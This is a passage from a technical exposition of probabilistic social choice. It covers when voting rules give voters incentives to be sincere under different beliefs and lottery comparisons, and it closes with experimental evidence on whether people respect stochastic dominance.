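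A failure of OBIC can be minor, as with the threshold of 0.995 in the plurality example, but some failures are much larger. d'Aspremont and Peleg consider beliefs close to the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. Suppose three voters have these rankings, each is 90% sure of each of the others' rankings, and the rule always elects an option that two of them rank first. When all three report these rankings, at least one option, say *c*, must win with probability 1/3 or more. Voter 1, who ranks *c* last, then expects it to win with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.27 if she is sincere. If she puts *b* first instead, *b* wins whenever voter 2 also ranks it first, so *c* wins with probability at most 0.1. The argument applies to both deterministic and randomized rules, and it still holds if the beliefs change slightly.

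Generic beliefs require a voter to expect something different from each of the other voters. In a large election she may have no reason to do so, and may instead treat their rankings as independent draws from a single distribution. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) shows that requiring sincerity for all beliefs of this kind is still very restrictive. A rule that meets this requirement, treats voters alike and satisfies a very weak form of unanimity must be close to random ballot.

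### Fitting the lottery to the beliefs

Rules that use chance can meet the incentive conditions more easily under generic beliefs, because their designer can choose probabilities that make the required equalities hold. d'Aspremont and Peleg choose such probabilities for committees in which some voter has a veto and her beliefs about the others don't depend on her own ranking.

Suppose that voter 1 needs the support of at least one of two colleagues. The rule treats one option, *a*, differently from the others. If voter 1 ranks another option first, that option wins. If she ranks *a* first, *a* wins unless both colleagues prefer her second choice to it. If both do, her second choice wins with a probability that the designer sets in advance, and otherwise *a* wins.

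Suppose a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* thinks there is a 0.2 probability that both colleagues prefer *b* to *a*, and a 0.4 probability that both prefer *c* to *a*. When both colleagues prefer the option she ranks second, the designer makes *a* lose with probability 1 if that option is *b* and 1/2 if it is *c*. Then *a* loses with probability 0.2 whichever option she ranks second, so she may as well rank *b* there truthfully. But if she actually thinks the probability that both prefer *c* to *a* is 0.3, ranking *c* second reduces the risk to 0.15. That lie leads to a lottery incomparable with the sincere one, so the designer has to know her beliefs exactly.

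Later work finds similar possibilities under generic independent beliefs. According to *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, some OBIC rules for two voters treat both voters alike and never elect a Pareto-dominated option, yet are not random dictatorships. *Some further results on random OBIC rules* identifies beliefs under which a rule can give compromise options a positive probability. This contrasts with the result for rules without chance.

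### Voters who expect others to agree with them

If a voter's beliefs depend on her own ranking, the two requirements in Majumdar and Sen's proof no longer combine into an equality. A voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and one with *a* ≻ *c* ≻ *b* can each think that *a* is more likely to win if she votes sincerely, because they expect different ballots from the other voters.

In the plurality example, suppose each voter thinks that each of the others shares her favourite with probability 0.4 and has each other favourite with probability 0.3. For voter 1, the chance of *c* is then 0.15 if she votes for *a* and 0.17 if she votes for *b*, so voting sincerely strictly dominates. The same holds for every other ranking, and small changes in these beliefs don't affect the result.

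Bhargava and colleagues study a form of agreement that they call top-set correlation. For every *k*, a voter must think it more likely that all the others have the same top *k* options as she does than that they all have any other particular set as their top *k*. They prove that every deterministic rule that is unanimous and neutral, and under which moving the winning option up a ballot never makes it lose, is OBIC for some beliefs of this kind. These beliefs can be arbitrarily close to uniform, and the rule remains OBIC if they change slightly.

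The proof starts from uniform beliefs and slightly raises the probability that all the others share the voter's exact ranking. It lowers the probabilities of the other combinations of rankings, especially those that lead to the results she likes least. Where the sincere ballot only tied with another ballot under uniform beliefs, a small change in beliefs could have broken the tie against it, but this slightly optimistic change breaks the tie in its favour.

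Bhargava and colleagues' other theorem covers more rules but assumes more extreme beliefs, in which each voter is more than 50% sure that everybody shares her ranking. They prove that a unanimous rule is OBIC for some range of top-set correlated beliefs if every gain from a lie has a matching loss. This means that if a lie replaces *x* with something better, *y*, against one combination of the others' ballots, there must be another combination against which sincerity gives *y* or better and the lie gives *x* or worse.

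They also claimed that the condition was necessary, but Bose and Roy (2022) found a counterexample in *Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"*. The table shows the part of the counterexample in which voter 1 ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and considers submitting *a* ≻ *c* ≻ *b*.

| Voter 2's ballot | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *c*, *b*, *a* |
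|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Winner if voter 1 is sincere | *a* | *a* | *c* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| Winner if she lies | *a* | *a* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* |

The lie replaces *c* with *a* in the third column, and no column has the reverse change. But it also replaces *a* with *b* in the fourth column and *b* with *c* in the fifth, and these two losses together outweigh the gain. Lying lowers the chance of *a* from 0.70 to 0.63 and the chance of *a* or *b* from 0.96 to 0.80. Bose and Roy replace the original condition with one that allows such chains of losses.

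A rule can be OBIC for some top-set correlated beliefs but not for others. Suppose voter 1 thinks that her two colleagues both rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* with probability 0.4, both rank *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* with probability 0.1, and both rank *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.4, one ranks *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* and the other ranks *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. These beliefs are top-set correlated, but under plurality a vote for *b* reduces the chance that *c* wins from about 0.23 to 0.1.

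Requiring sincerity for all such beliefs is much more demanding. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) shows that this requirement is still weaker than strategyproofness, but that an efficient rule can meet it only if it is a dictatorship. The correlation assumption also excludes many of the voters most tempted to vote strategically, because someone who supports a minor candidate usually knows that most people don't share her favourite.

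### Rare checks in large electorates

In a large electorate, a voter's ballot rarely changes the result, so a small incentive for sincerity may be enough. In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato add such an incentive to any deterministic rule that uses rankings and treats voters alike. With probability $1-q$, the ordinary rule picks the winner. With probability *q*, a random check draws one voter and two options, and elects the option she ranks higher on her ballot. Unlike Kirneva and Nuñez's random checks, this one sometimes decides the result even in equilibrium.

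Let there be *n* voters and *m* options, and scale a voter's utilities from 0 to 1. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest utility gap between options that she doesn't consider equally good. A lie reverses at least one pair of options, so if the check draws her, she loses at least $2\gamma/(m(m-1))$ on average. Under the ordinary rule, a lie can help only if the vote is nearly tied, meaning that one voter could change the result. If she thinks that a near-tie has probability $\tau$, her expected gain from lying is at most $\tau$. Sincerity is therefore best if

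$$\frac{q}{n}\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{m(m-1)} \;\ge\; (1-q)\,\tau .$$

Núñez and Pivato assume that $n\tau$ approaches zero as the electorate grows. If $q=\sqrt{n\tau}$, the check becomes increasingly rare and the utility gap that guarantees sincerity also shrinks to zero. The voters' beliefs may differ and may be wrong, as long as every voter considers near-ties unlikely enough.

Suppose all voters' utility gaps exceed some fixed minimum, and their beliefs about one another's true rankings make near-ties unlikely enough. The same inequality then implies that sincere voting by everyone is a Bayesian equilibrium in every sufficiently large electorate. In this equilibrium, the result almost always matches that of the ordinary rule. The theorem does not exclude other equilibria.

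For approval voting, the check draws one voter and one option. If the voter approved that option, it wins. Otherwise, a second draw elects an option at random. A voter then does best by approving the options that are better than average for her, which is how Núñez and Pivato define a sincere approval ballot.

SD alone is not enough for these results. Under plurality, a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* may be able to lower the chance of *c* by putting *b* first. If the check draws her, it never elects *c*, whether she puts *a* or *b* first. So for any *q* below 1, the lie still lowers the overall chance of *c*, and the sincere lottery does not dominate. The check deters her only if she likes *a* sufficiently more than *b*, so the minimum utility gap is necessary.

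The results also depend on how close a voter expects the race to be. Suppose there are 10,000 voters and three options, one of them far behind. A voter who treats the other votes as independent and expects the leader to win by five percentage points should put the chance of a near-tie at about 3 in 100 million. A check with probability 1.7% is then enough to make sincerity best for anyone whose utility gaps are at least about 0.05. With 1,000 voters and the same expected margin, the chance of a near-tie is about 0.7%, and the inequality holds for such voters only if the check decides more than 99% of elections.

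Uniform beliefs violate the assumption about near-ties for any neutral rule. Núñez and Pivato consider such beliefs unrealistic, and many neutral rules are OBIC under them anyway. Núñez and Pivato also give a second condition, meant to cover voters who see no clear leader. No beliefs can satisfy it in a large electorate, because it requires the possible lead of one option over another to spread over a range that grows faster than the number of voters, and no lead can exceed that number.

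Ordinary uncertainty about who is ahead is a bigger problem. Suppose a supporter of *a* is sure that it can't win under plurality. She thinks that *b*'s share of the other votes is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, with the rest going to *c*. Voting for *b* instead of *a* raises *b*'s chance of winning under plurality by about $2.5/n$. If $u(b)=1/2$, this raises her expected utility by $1.25/n$ when plurality decides, while the same vote lowers it by only $1/(6n)$ on average when the check decides. Both amounts are proportional to $1/n$, so the check would have to decide at least 88% of elections to keep her sincere, however many people vote.

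## What changes if voters are assumed to compare lotteries differently?

Suppose a group uses the Condorcet rule and, if there is no Condorcet winner, picks one of the options at random with equal probability. If three voters rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*, each option wins with probability 1/3. Voter 1 can make *b* win for certain by swapping *a* and *b* on her ballot, but if $u(a) = 1$ and $u(c) = 0$, she gains only if $u(b)$ is above 1/2.

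This lie is a successful manipulation under SD-strategyproofness but not under weak SD-strategyproofness, because the new lottery doesn't strictly dominate the sincere one. One could instead replace SD with a comparison that ranks the two lotteries. Weakening strategyproofness or replacing SD affects which voting rules are possible, and replacing SD also affects which votes are stable.

### Rules that pass the weak test

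The Condorcet rule passes the weak test when voters submit strict rankings. Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes sincerely. If *x* is a voter's last choice, she already gives it no support, so she can't stop it from winning. If she ranks *x* higher, a lie can replace it only with something she likes less or with an equal draw, which might elect her last choice. If there is no Condorcet winner, a lie may create one, but it can't be her favourite, which already has all the support she can give. She would then lose her favourite's chance of winning the draw.

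Brandt and Lederer give a recipe for many more such rules. Each option gets a score, and its probability of winning is its share of the total. When a voter swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, the scores must meet three conditions:

- Only the scores of those two options may change.
- The option that moves up may not lose points.
- If the option that moves up keeps the same score, so does the other.

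The recipe also covers the Condorcet rule, because it allows one option to have an infinite score and win for certain. SD-strategyproof rules are the special case in which the total never changes.

To see why the recipe works, suppose all scores are positive and finite and a voter's lie changes the lottery. If the total score rises, her favourite gets a smaller share, because the lie can't have added to its score. If the total score falls, her last choice gets a larger share, because the lie can't have reduced its score. If the total score stays the same, then among the options whose scores change, the one she truly ranks highest must have lost points. In all three cases, at least one running total is lower than under the sincere ballot.

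One rule of this kind makes each option's probability proportional to the square of the number of voters who rank it first. It failed the strong test in the earlier example with seven voters, where three name *b*, three name *c* and the last ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. Naming *b* instead lowers the chance of *a* from 1/19 to 0, so the last voter's lie doesn't dominate the truth. But she gains from it whenever $u(b)$ is above 0.32.

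Higher powers bring the rule arbitrarily close to plurality, which Brandt and Lederer count as an advantage. With tenth powers, the same lie lowers the chance of electing *a* by 1 in 118,000 and raises the chance of *b* from 0.50 to 0.95. The voter gains unless $u(b)$ is below about 0.00002, yet the rule is still weakly SD-strategyproof. One can therefore infer little from weak SD-strategyproofness about how many voters would want to lie.

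The weak test also permits rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one and give Pareto-dominated options almost no chance. One such rule elects any Condorcet winner for certain and otherwise makes probabilities proportional to a high power of the options' Copeland scores. An option's Copeland score is the number of options it beats in majority votes, plus half the number it ties with. A Pareto-dominated option always scores at least one point less than the option that dominates it, so a high enough power makes its probability as small as desired. By contrast, an SD-strategyproof rule can't guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/*m*.

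### What the weak test still rules out

The table lists combinations that no weakly SD-strategyproof rule can achieve with *m* options and *n* voters. An even-chance rule always draws from a list in which each option has an equal chance. A pairwise rule uses only the majority margins between pairs of options.

| Rankings | Numbers | Impossible combination |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | *m* ≥ 5, odd *n* ≥ 5 | even-chance, always elects a Condorcet winner, never elects a Pareto-dominated option |
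| Strict | *m* ≥ 5, one rule for electorates of every size | pairwise, neutral, never elects a Pareto-dominated option |
| Ties allowed | *m* ≥ 4, *n* ≥ 4 | anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient |
| Ties allowed | *m* ≥ 3, *n* ≥ 3 | even-chance, never elects a Pareto-dominated option, draws on the favourites of more than two fixed voters |

The third theorem is by Brandl and colleagues, and the others are by Brandt and Lederer. The size limits in the first theorem are tight, since suitable rules exist for up to four options or up to four voters. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that weakly SD-strategyproof rules of any kind, not only even-chance ones, cannot both elect every Condorcet winner and exclude every Pareto-dominated option.

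The proof for pairwise rules ends with three voters who rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *e* ≻ *c* ≻ *d*, *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *e* ≻ *a* ≻ *d* and *e* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *d*. Under the conditions, the rule must choose *a*, *b* and *e* with probability 1/3 each. If the second voter swaps *e* and *a* in her reported ranking, the rule must instead choose *a*, *b* and *c* with probability 1/3 each. She prefers *c* to *e*, so the lottery she gets by lying strictly dominates the one she gets by voting honestly.

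Ties in the rankings make the conflict much sharper. A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery dominates it for every voter, strictly for at least one. Take four voters, with braces around tied options:

- voter 1: {*a*, *c*} ≻ {*b*, *d*}
- voter 2: {*b*, *d*} ≻ {*a*, *c*}
- voter 3: {*a*, *d*} ≻ *b* ≻ *c*
- voter 4: {*b*, *c*} ≻ *a* ≻ *d*

Random serial dictatorship, which draws the order of the voters at random, gives *a* and *b* probabilities of 7/24 each and *c* and *d* 5/24 each. A coin toss between *a* and *b* is just as good as this lottery for voters 1 and 2, and strictly dominates it for voters 3 and 4. The profile stays the same if we swap voters 1 and 2, voters 3 and 4, *a* and *b*, and *c* and *d* at the same time. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore give *a* the same probability as *b*, and *c* the same probability as *d*. SD-efficiency then leaves only the coin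 toss between *a* and *b*.

Brandl and colleagues used their automated solver to find a set of such profiles, with four voters and four options, whose requirements contradict one another. For each lie, the weak test requires the sincere ballot either to lead to an equally good lottery or to do better on at least one running total. They reduced the contradiction to 94 constraints on 47 profiles and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The contradiction extends to larger elections because a rule for more voters and options would yield one for four of each, with the extra voters indifferent among all options and the others ranking the extra options last. Brandt and Lederer later found a proof that uses only 13 profiles and takes less than two pages.

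Random serial dictatorship meets every condition except SD-efficiency, and a fixed serial dictatorship meets every condition except anonymity. Nobody knows whether neutrality is necessary. The theorem also settled a disagreement over whether a suitable rule exists. Researchers had conjectured in 2013 that none does, but Brandl (2014), in *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice*, argued that one does. That argument requires a continuous map, but the map picks one voter who could gain by lying and shifts probability to her favourite, so it can jump when it picks a different voter.

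*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* had already proved the theorem for rules that extend random ballot. In the last step of the proof, every voter has a single favourite, so the rule must give *a*, *b* and *c* their random-ballot probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. One voter ranks *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *d*. If she claims to like *b* and *c* equally, the earlier steps imply that the rule must choose between *b* and *c* with equal probability. Under her true ranking, this lottery strictly dominates the one she gets by voting honestly.

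Under the result for even-chance rules with ties, the only rules that remain possible are those that draw from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. Karmokar and colleagues found a similar limit for randomly drawn shortlists.

### Other ways to compare *q* and *r*

Stochastic dominance leaves some lotteries unranked, but we can assume that voters use a more complete comparison. *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, 2016) studies the downward lexicographic comparison, in which a voter prefers the lottery that gives her favourite the higher chance. If those chances are equal, she compares the chances of her second choice, and so on down her ranking. Under the upward lexicographic comparison, she starts at the bottom of her ranking and looks first for the lower chance of her worst option. Under pairwise comparison, a voter imagines an independent draw from each lottery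 and prefers the lottery more likely to give the better result.

The table applies these comparisons to *r* = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and *q* = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for a voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*.

| Comparison | Value for *r* | Value for *q* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward lexicographic | 0.5 chance of *a* | 0.4 chance of *a* | *r* |
| Upward lexicographic | 0.4 chance of *c* | 0.3 chance of *c* | *q* |
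| Pairwise comparison | better draw with probability 0.33 | better draw with probability 0.32 | *r* |
| Expected utility | $0.5+0.1\,u(b)$ | $0.4+0.3\,u(b)$ | *r* if $u(b)<1/2$, *q* if $u(b)>1/2$ |

Under pairwise comparison, *r* gives the better result if it draws *a* and *q* does not (0.5 × 0.6), or if it draws *b* and *q* draws *c* (0.1 × 0.3), for a total probability of 0.33. The probability that *q* gives the better result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. Otherwise, both lotteries draw the same result.

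The lexicographic comparisons describe extreme tastes. For any given pair of lotteries, a downward lexicographic voter chooses like someone whose $u(b)$ is just above 0, and an upward lexicographic voter like someone whose $u(b)$ is just below 1. Pairwise comparison lies between them. With three options, multiplying out its definition shows that a voter prefers the lottery *p* with the higher value of

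$$\frac{1-p(c)}{1-p(a)},$$

the chance of avoiding the worst option divided by the chance of missing the best. The ratio is 1.2 for *r* and about 1.17 for *q*. It is 1 both for *b* for certain and for an equal draw from all three options, so a pairwise voter is indifferent between those two.

With four options, pairwise comparison can be intransitive. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives the example of a voter who ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *d*. She is indifferent between *b* for certain and a coin toss between *a* and *d*. She is also indifferent between that coin toss and one between *b* and *c*. But she prefers *b* for certain to the coin toss between *b* and *c*.

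They also construct a profile of eight voters and five options in which a series of improvements leads back to the starting lottery. The group moves from a coin toss between *a* and *b* to *c* for certain, then to a coin toss between *d* and *e*, then back to the first coin toss. By pairwise comparison, each move makes some voters better off and none worse off. Such a cycle is impossible under SD, because each improvement would raise the sum of the voters' expected utilities.

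### Which votes remain stable?

All these comparisons agree with SD wherever SD ranks two lotteries. A strictly dominating deviation therefore remains profitable, and an SD-Nash equilibrium in the strong sense remains an equilibrium. Only weak SD-Nash equilibria may stop being equilibria, because they may depend on how a voter compares two lotteries that SD does not rank. With two options, SD ranks every pair of lotteries, so the results on majority voting with random checks do not change.

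The plurality example with three voters, whose rankings again form the cycle, shows the differences. SD fails to rank a deviation against voting sincerely only when the deviation switches the outcome between a three-way tie and a certain win for the voter's second choice.

| Votes of voters 1, 2, 3 | Result | Downward lexicographic | Pairwise | Upward lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *b*, *b* | *b* wins | stable | stable | stable |
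| *a*, *b*, *a* | *a* wins | voter 3 deviates | stable | stable |
| *b*, *b*, *c* | *b* wins | voter 1 deviates | stable | stable |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | three-way tie | stable | stable | all want to deviate |

Downward lexicographic voters accept any risk for a chance of their favourite, so sincere voting is stable and the two lopsided votes for a compromise are not. The reverse is true of upward lexicographic voters. Pairwise voters are indifferent to every open deviation, so the extra assumption leaves all four profiles stable.

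Assuming that voters compare lotteries differently rules out some choices in the two-ballot method of Heitzig and Simmons, where anyone who refuses a consensus on *C* brings back the benchmark lottery. Under SD, it was unclear whether any of the ten voters would refuse. Downward lexicographic voters always refuse, because the benchmark lottery gives their favourite some chance of winning and the compromise gives it none. Upward lexicographic voters accept any compromise other than their last choice if the benchmark lottery gives their last choice some chance of winning. Pairwise voters who rank *C* second accept it unless more than half the electorate shares their favourite, so in the example the six supporters of *A* refuse and the four supporters of *B* accept.

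Whether random ballot is efficient also depends on how voters compare lotteries. With strict rankings, random ballot elects only options that are somebody's favourite. Any other lottery gives at least one of these options a lower chance, which is worse for its supporters under downward lexicographic comparison. Random ballot is therefore both efficient and strategyproof under that comparison. Under upward lexicographic comparison, two voters who rank *x* ≻ *y* ≻ *z* and *z* ≻ *y* ≻ *x* would both prefer *y* for certain to random ballot's lottery between *x* and *z*. Brandl and colleagues report an earlier theorem that no anonymous rule is both efficient and strategyproof under that comparison, even with strict rankings.

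### Pairwise comparison makes efficiency harder

Random ballot is SD-strategyproof, so it is also strategyproof under pairwise comparison. But it is no longer efficient. Suppose three voters rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, one ranks *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* and one ranks *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. Random ballot gives *a* a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Electing *a* for certain is better for the first three voters. The other two are indifferent, since random ballot is as likely to give each of them something better than *a* as something worse. Under SD, the two lotteries are incomparable for these two voters, so the change doesn't count as an improvement.

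Brandt and colleagues prove that no rule combines strategyproofness under pairwise comparison with either of the following:

- electing every Condorcet winner for certain, if there are at least four options and an odd number of at least five voters;
- anonymity, neutrality and efficiency under pairwise comparison, if there are at least four options and at least three voters, but not four or six.

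Both results assume strict rankings. The second marks a real loss compared with SD, since random ballot meets the corresponding conditions under SD.

The proof of the first result uses the fact that a pairwise voter prefers a lottery to getting *x* for certain if the lottery is more likely to give her something better than *x* than something worse. The proof considers a profile with a cycle and three changes of ballot, each of which leads to or from a profile with a Condorcet winner. To prevent lies, the probabilities in the cycle must satisfy $p(a)\le p(d)\le p(b)\le p(a)$, and every other option must have probability zero, so *a*, *b* and *d* each win with probability 1/3. In a second cycle, *a*, *b* and *c* must have equal chances instead. One voter can move from the second cycle to the first by changing her ballot, and because she prefers *d* to *c*, this lie succeeds even under SD.

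The maximal lotteries rule shows the other side of the tradeoff. It chooses a lottery *p* such that, if one outcome is drawn from *p* and one from any other lottery *q*, a randomly drawn voter is at least as likely to prefer the outcome from *p* as the one from *q*. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists and is efficient under pairwise comparison. But suppose two voters rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, two rank *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and one ranks *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*. The rule gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If one of the voters with *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* submits *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* instead, the probabilities become 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. This moves 2/5 of the probability from her last choice to her second, so the rule fails the weak SD test too.

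With three options, neither impossibility holds. If there are no majority ties, the Condorcet rule is strategyproof under pairwise comparison because a voter who can switch the result between a three-way draw and her second choice is indifferent between them. Brandt and colleagues extend the rule to profiles with majority ties. They prove that, for three options, their version is the only anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof rule whose result doesn't change when two voters with opposite rankings join.

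### Rules that are safe for some voters

The previous approaches either ignore incomparable lotteries or assume that all voters compare them in the same way. Lederer keeps expected utility and asks for which utility functions a rule is strategyproof. A rule is *U*-strategyproof if no voter with a utility function in the set *U* can raise her expected utility by lying. If *U* contains every utility function, this is SD-strategyproofness. With three options, the values of $u(b)$ for which a rule is strategyproof form an interval for each ranking, because a rule that is strategyproof for two utility functions is also strategyproof for every mixture of them.

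| Rule for three options | Safe for voters with |
|---|---|
| Random ballot | any $u(b)$ |
| Elect an option with at least $n-k$ first places, otherwise use random ballot | $u(b)\le 1/(k+1)$ |
| Elect an option with a majority of first places, otherwise draw equally from all first choices | $u(b)\le 1/2$ |
| Condorcet rule | $u(b)=1/2$ |

The second rule shows where the thresholds come from. Take ten voters and *k* = 1, so that nine first places are enough to win for certain. Eight voters name *b*, one names *c*, and the last ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. A sincere ballot gives her $0.1+0.8\,u(b)$, while naming *b* gives her $u(b)$. She gains from lying if $u(b)$ is above 1/2. For any number of options, the rule is safe exactly for voters whose utilities satisfy

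$$u_1-u_2 \;\ge\; k\,(u_2-u_m),$$

where $u_j$ is the utility of a voter's *j*-th choice. The third rule is safe for any voter whose second choice is worth no more to her than the average of all the options.

These limits are close to the best possible for rules that use only how often each option appears in each place on the ballots. With three options and at least three voters, no such rule can guarantee victory to an option that all but *k* voters rank first and also be safe, even if safety is required for only one value of $u(b)$ above 1/2. This holds for every *k* from 1 up to just under half the electorate. Other rules can do better. Using a computer, Lederer found one for four voters and three options that is safe for $u(b)$ between 1/3 and 2/3 and elects any option that three voters rank first.

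With at least four options and five, seven, or at least nine voters, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is safe, even if all voters have utilities with the same spacing, whatever that spacing is. With three options, such a rule can be safe only if the spacing is equal, with $u(b)=1/2$. The Condorcet rule is then safe, and every other safe rule that elects Condorcet winners must agree with it unless there are majority ties.

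Voters who are nearly indifferent between their first two choices cause the most trouble. Lederer proves that if a rule never elects a Pareto-dominated option and is safe for voters with

$$u_1-u_2\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(u_2-u_3),$$

then it can't guarantee an option with $\ell$ of the *n* first places a probability of $\ell/n+\varepsilon$ or more, for any $\ell$ from 1 to $n-1$. This holds for at least three options and three voters. With three options and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem applies to voters whose $u(b)$ is at least about 0.95. An organiser who thinks that such voters are rare can use a more decisive rule than random ballot, but has to justify that belief with information that the rankings don't contain.

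### When is it better to stay at home?

A voter can also influence the lottery by abstaining. Suppose one voter ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*, two rank *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c*, and the group uses the Condorcet rule. Option *b* wins for certain. If another voter with *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* joins them, *a* and *b* tie, so there is no Condorcet winner and each option wins with probability 1/3. SD doesn't determine whether she should vote. A downward lexicographic voter votes, an upward lexicographic voter abstains, and a pairwise voter is indifferent. An expected-utility voter does better by abstaining if $u(b)$ is above 1/2.

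Aziz distinguishes three standards for a voting rule. Participation requires that abstaining never give a voter a strictly better lottery than voting. Strong participation requires that voting always give a lottery at least as good as abstaining would, so the two lotteries cannot be incomparable. Very strong participation adds that voting must give a strictly better lottery whenever an improvement is possible.

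Random ballot meets the very strong standard under SD. If a voter joins *n* others, every option keeps a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of its probability and her favourite receives the remaining $1/(n+1)$. The new lottery strictly dominates the old one unless her favourite was already certain to win. Aziz shows that any rule that meets this standard under SD also meets it under every complete comparison that agrees with SD, so random ballot meets it under the two lexicographic comparisons and pairwise comparison. In the other direction, a rule that meets the basic standard under one of these comparisons also meets it under SD.

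A rule can be strategyproof without rewarding people for voting. Under serial dictatorship, earlier voters may leave only one option for a voter late in the order, so her ballot has no effect. When rankings may contain ties, random serial dictatorship meets the very strong standard under SD, and Aziz proves that the maximal recursive rule does too. The maximal recursive rule's probabilities are much easier to compute, but neither rule is SD-efficient. Choosing with equal probability among the options with the most Borda points is SD-efficient and meets the strong standard, but a single voter often cannot change the result.

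Maximal lotteries do better under pairwise comparison than under SD. They fail strong participation under SD because abstaining can lead to a lottery that is incomparable to the one from voting. A voter who uses pairwise comparison can compare the two, and never prefers the lottery from abstaining. Maximal lotteries still fail very strong participation, since one more voter may be unable to unseat a Condorcet winner.

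Brandt and colleagues prove that no other anonymous and neutral rule can fill this gap. With at least four options, efficiency under pairwise comparison conflicts with very strong participation. Their proof starts with ten voters. Six rank *a* first and the other three options in all six possible orders. The other four rank *a* second:

- *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* ≻ *d* and *b* ≻ *a* ≻ *d* ≻ *c*
- *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *d* and *c* ≻ *a* ≻ *d* ≻ *b*

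Options *b* and *c* have symmetric positions, so they must have equal chances, and efficiency then requires *a* to win for certain. Now a voter with *d* ≻ *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* joins. Voting must make her strictly better off, so *d* must become more likely than *b* and *c* together. Finally, a voter with *d* ≻ *a* ≻ *c* ≻ *b* joins. Options *b*, *c* and *d* now all have symmetric positions, and efficiency again requires *a* to win for certain. But this last voter prefers the previous lottery, in which *d* was more likely than *b* and *c* together, so she would have been better off not voting.

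## Do people choose as stochastic dominance says they should?

A proof based on SD assumes that people choose the dominating lottery and that they can tell which ballot leads to it. Experiments with gambles test the first assumption, because the experimenter states the probabilities and participants only have to choose. Experiments on voting and on assigning objects mostly test the second, because participants have to work out how their ballots affect the outcome.

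### Plain and hidden dominance

In 1986, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described gambles in which the colour of a marble drawn from a box determines the prize. They asked 88 people to choose between gambles A and B, and 124 people to choose between gambles C and D.

| Gamble | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
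| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people chose it. C is the same gamble as A, and D is the same as B, except that colours with equal prizes have been merged. Yet 58% of 124 people chose C, even though one participant in ten played the chosen gamble for real money. A green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, so comparing the gambles colour by colour makes C, the worse gamble, look better. The result shows that many people miss hidden dominance, but it doesn't show that most do, because 58% is not significantly more than half in a sample of this size.

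Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, found that a clear majority of participants violated stochastic dominance by choosing the worse of two gambles. Both gambles were variants of one with a 0.9 chance of $96 and a 0.1 chance of $12. The better variant replaced a 0.05 chance of $12 with a 0.05 chance of $14, and the worse one replaced a 0.05 chance of $96 with a 0.05 chance of $90.

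| Gamble | Prizes | Chance of $96 | $90 or more | $14 or more | $12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $96 (0.90), $14 (0.05), $12 (0.05) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Worse | $96 (0.85), $90 (0.05), $12 (0.10) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The better gamble strictly dominates, but 73 of 100 undergraduates chose the worse one. They faced four such pairs, scattered among 134 choices, and violated dominance 70% of the time. Forty-one chose the worse gamble in all four pairs, and only nine never did. On average, the participants were willing to pay about $8 to have the worse gamble instead of the better one.

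The same people chose the worse gamble only 4% of the time in twelve other pairs where the dominance was obvious. Birnbaum and Navarrete had excluded four people who got more than two of these pairs wrong. In six of the pairs, both gambles offered the same prizes and one gave a better prize a higher probability. Voters face the same kind of comparison when they have two options, or when their ballot only moves probability to their favourite. For proofs that rely on such comparisons, 4% is a better guide than 70%, although voters may make further mistakes when they work out the probabilities.

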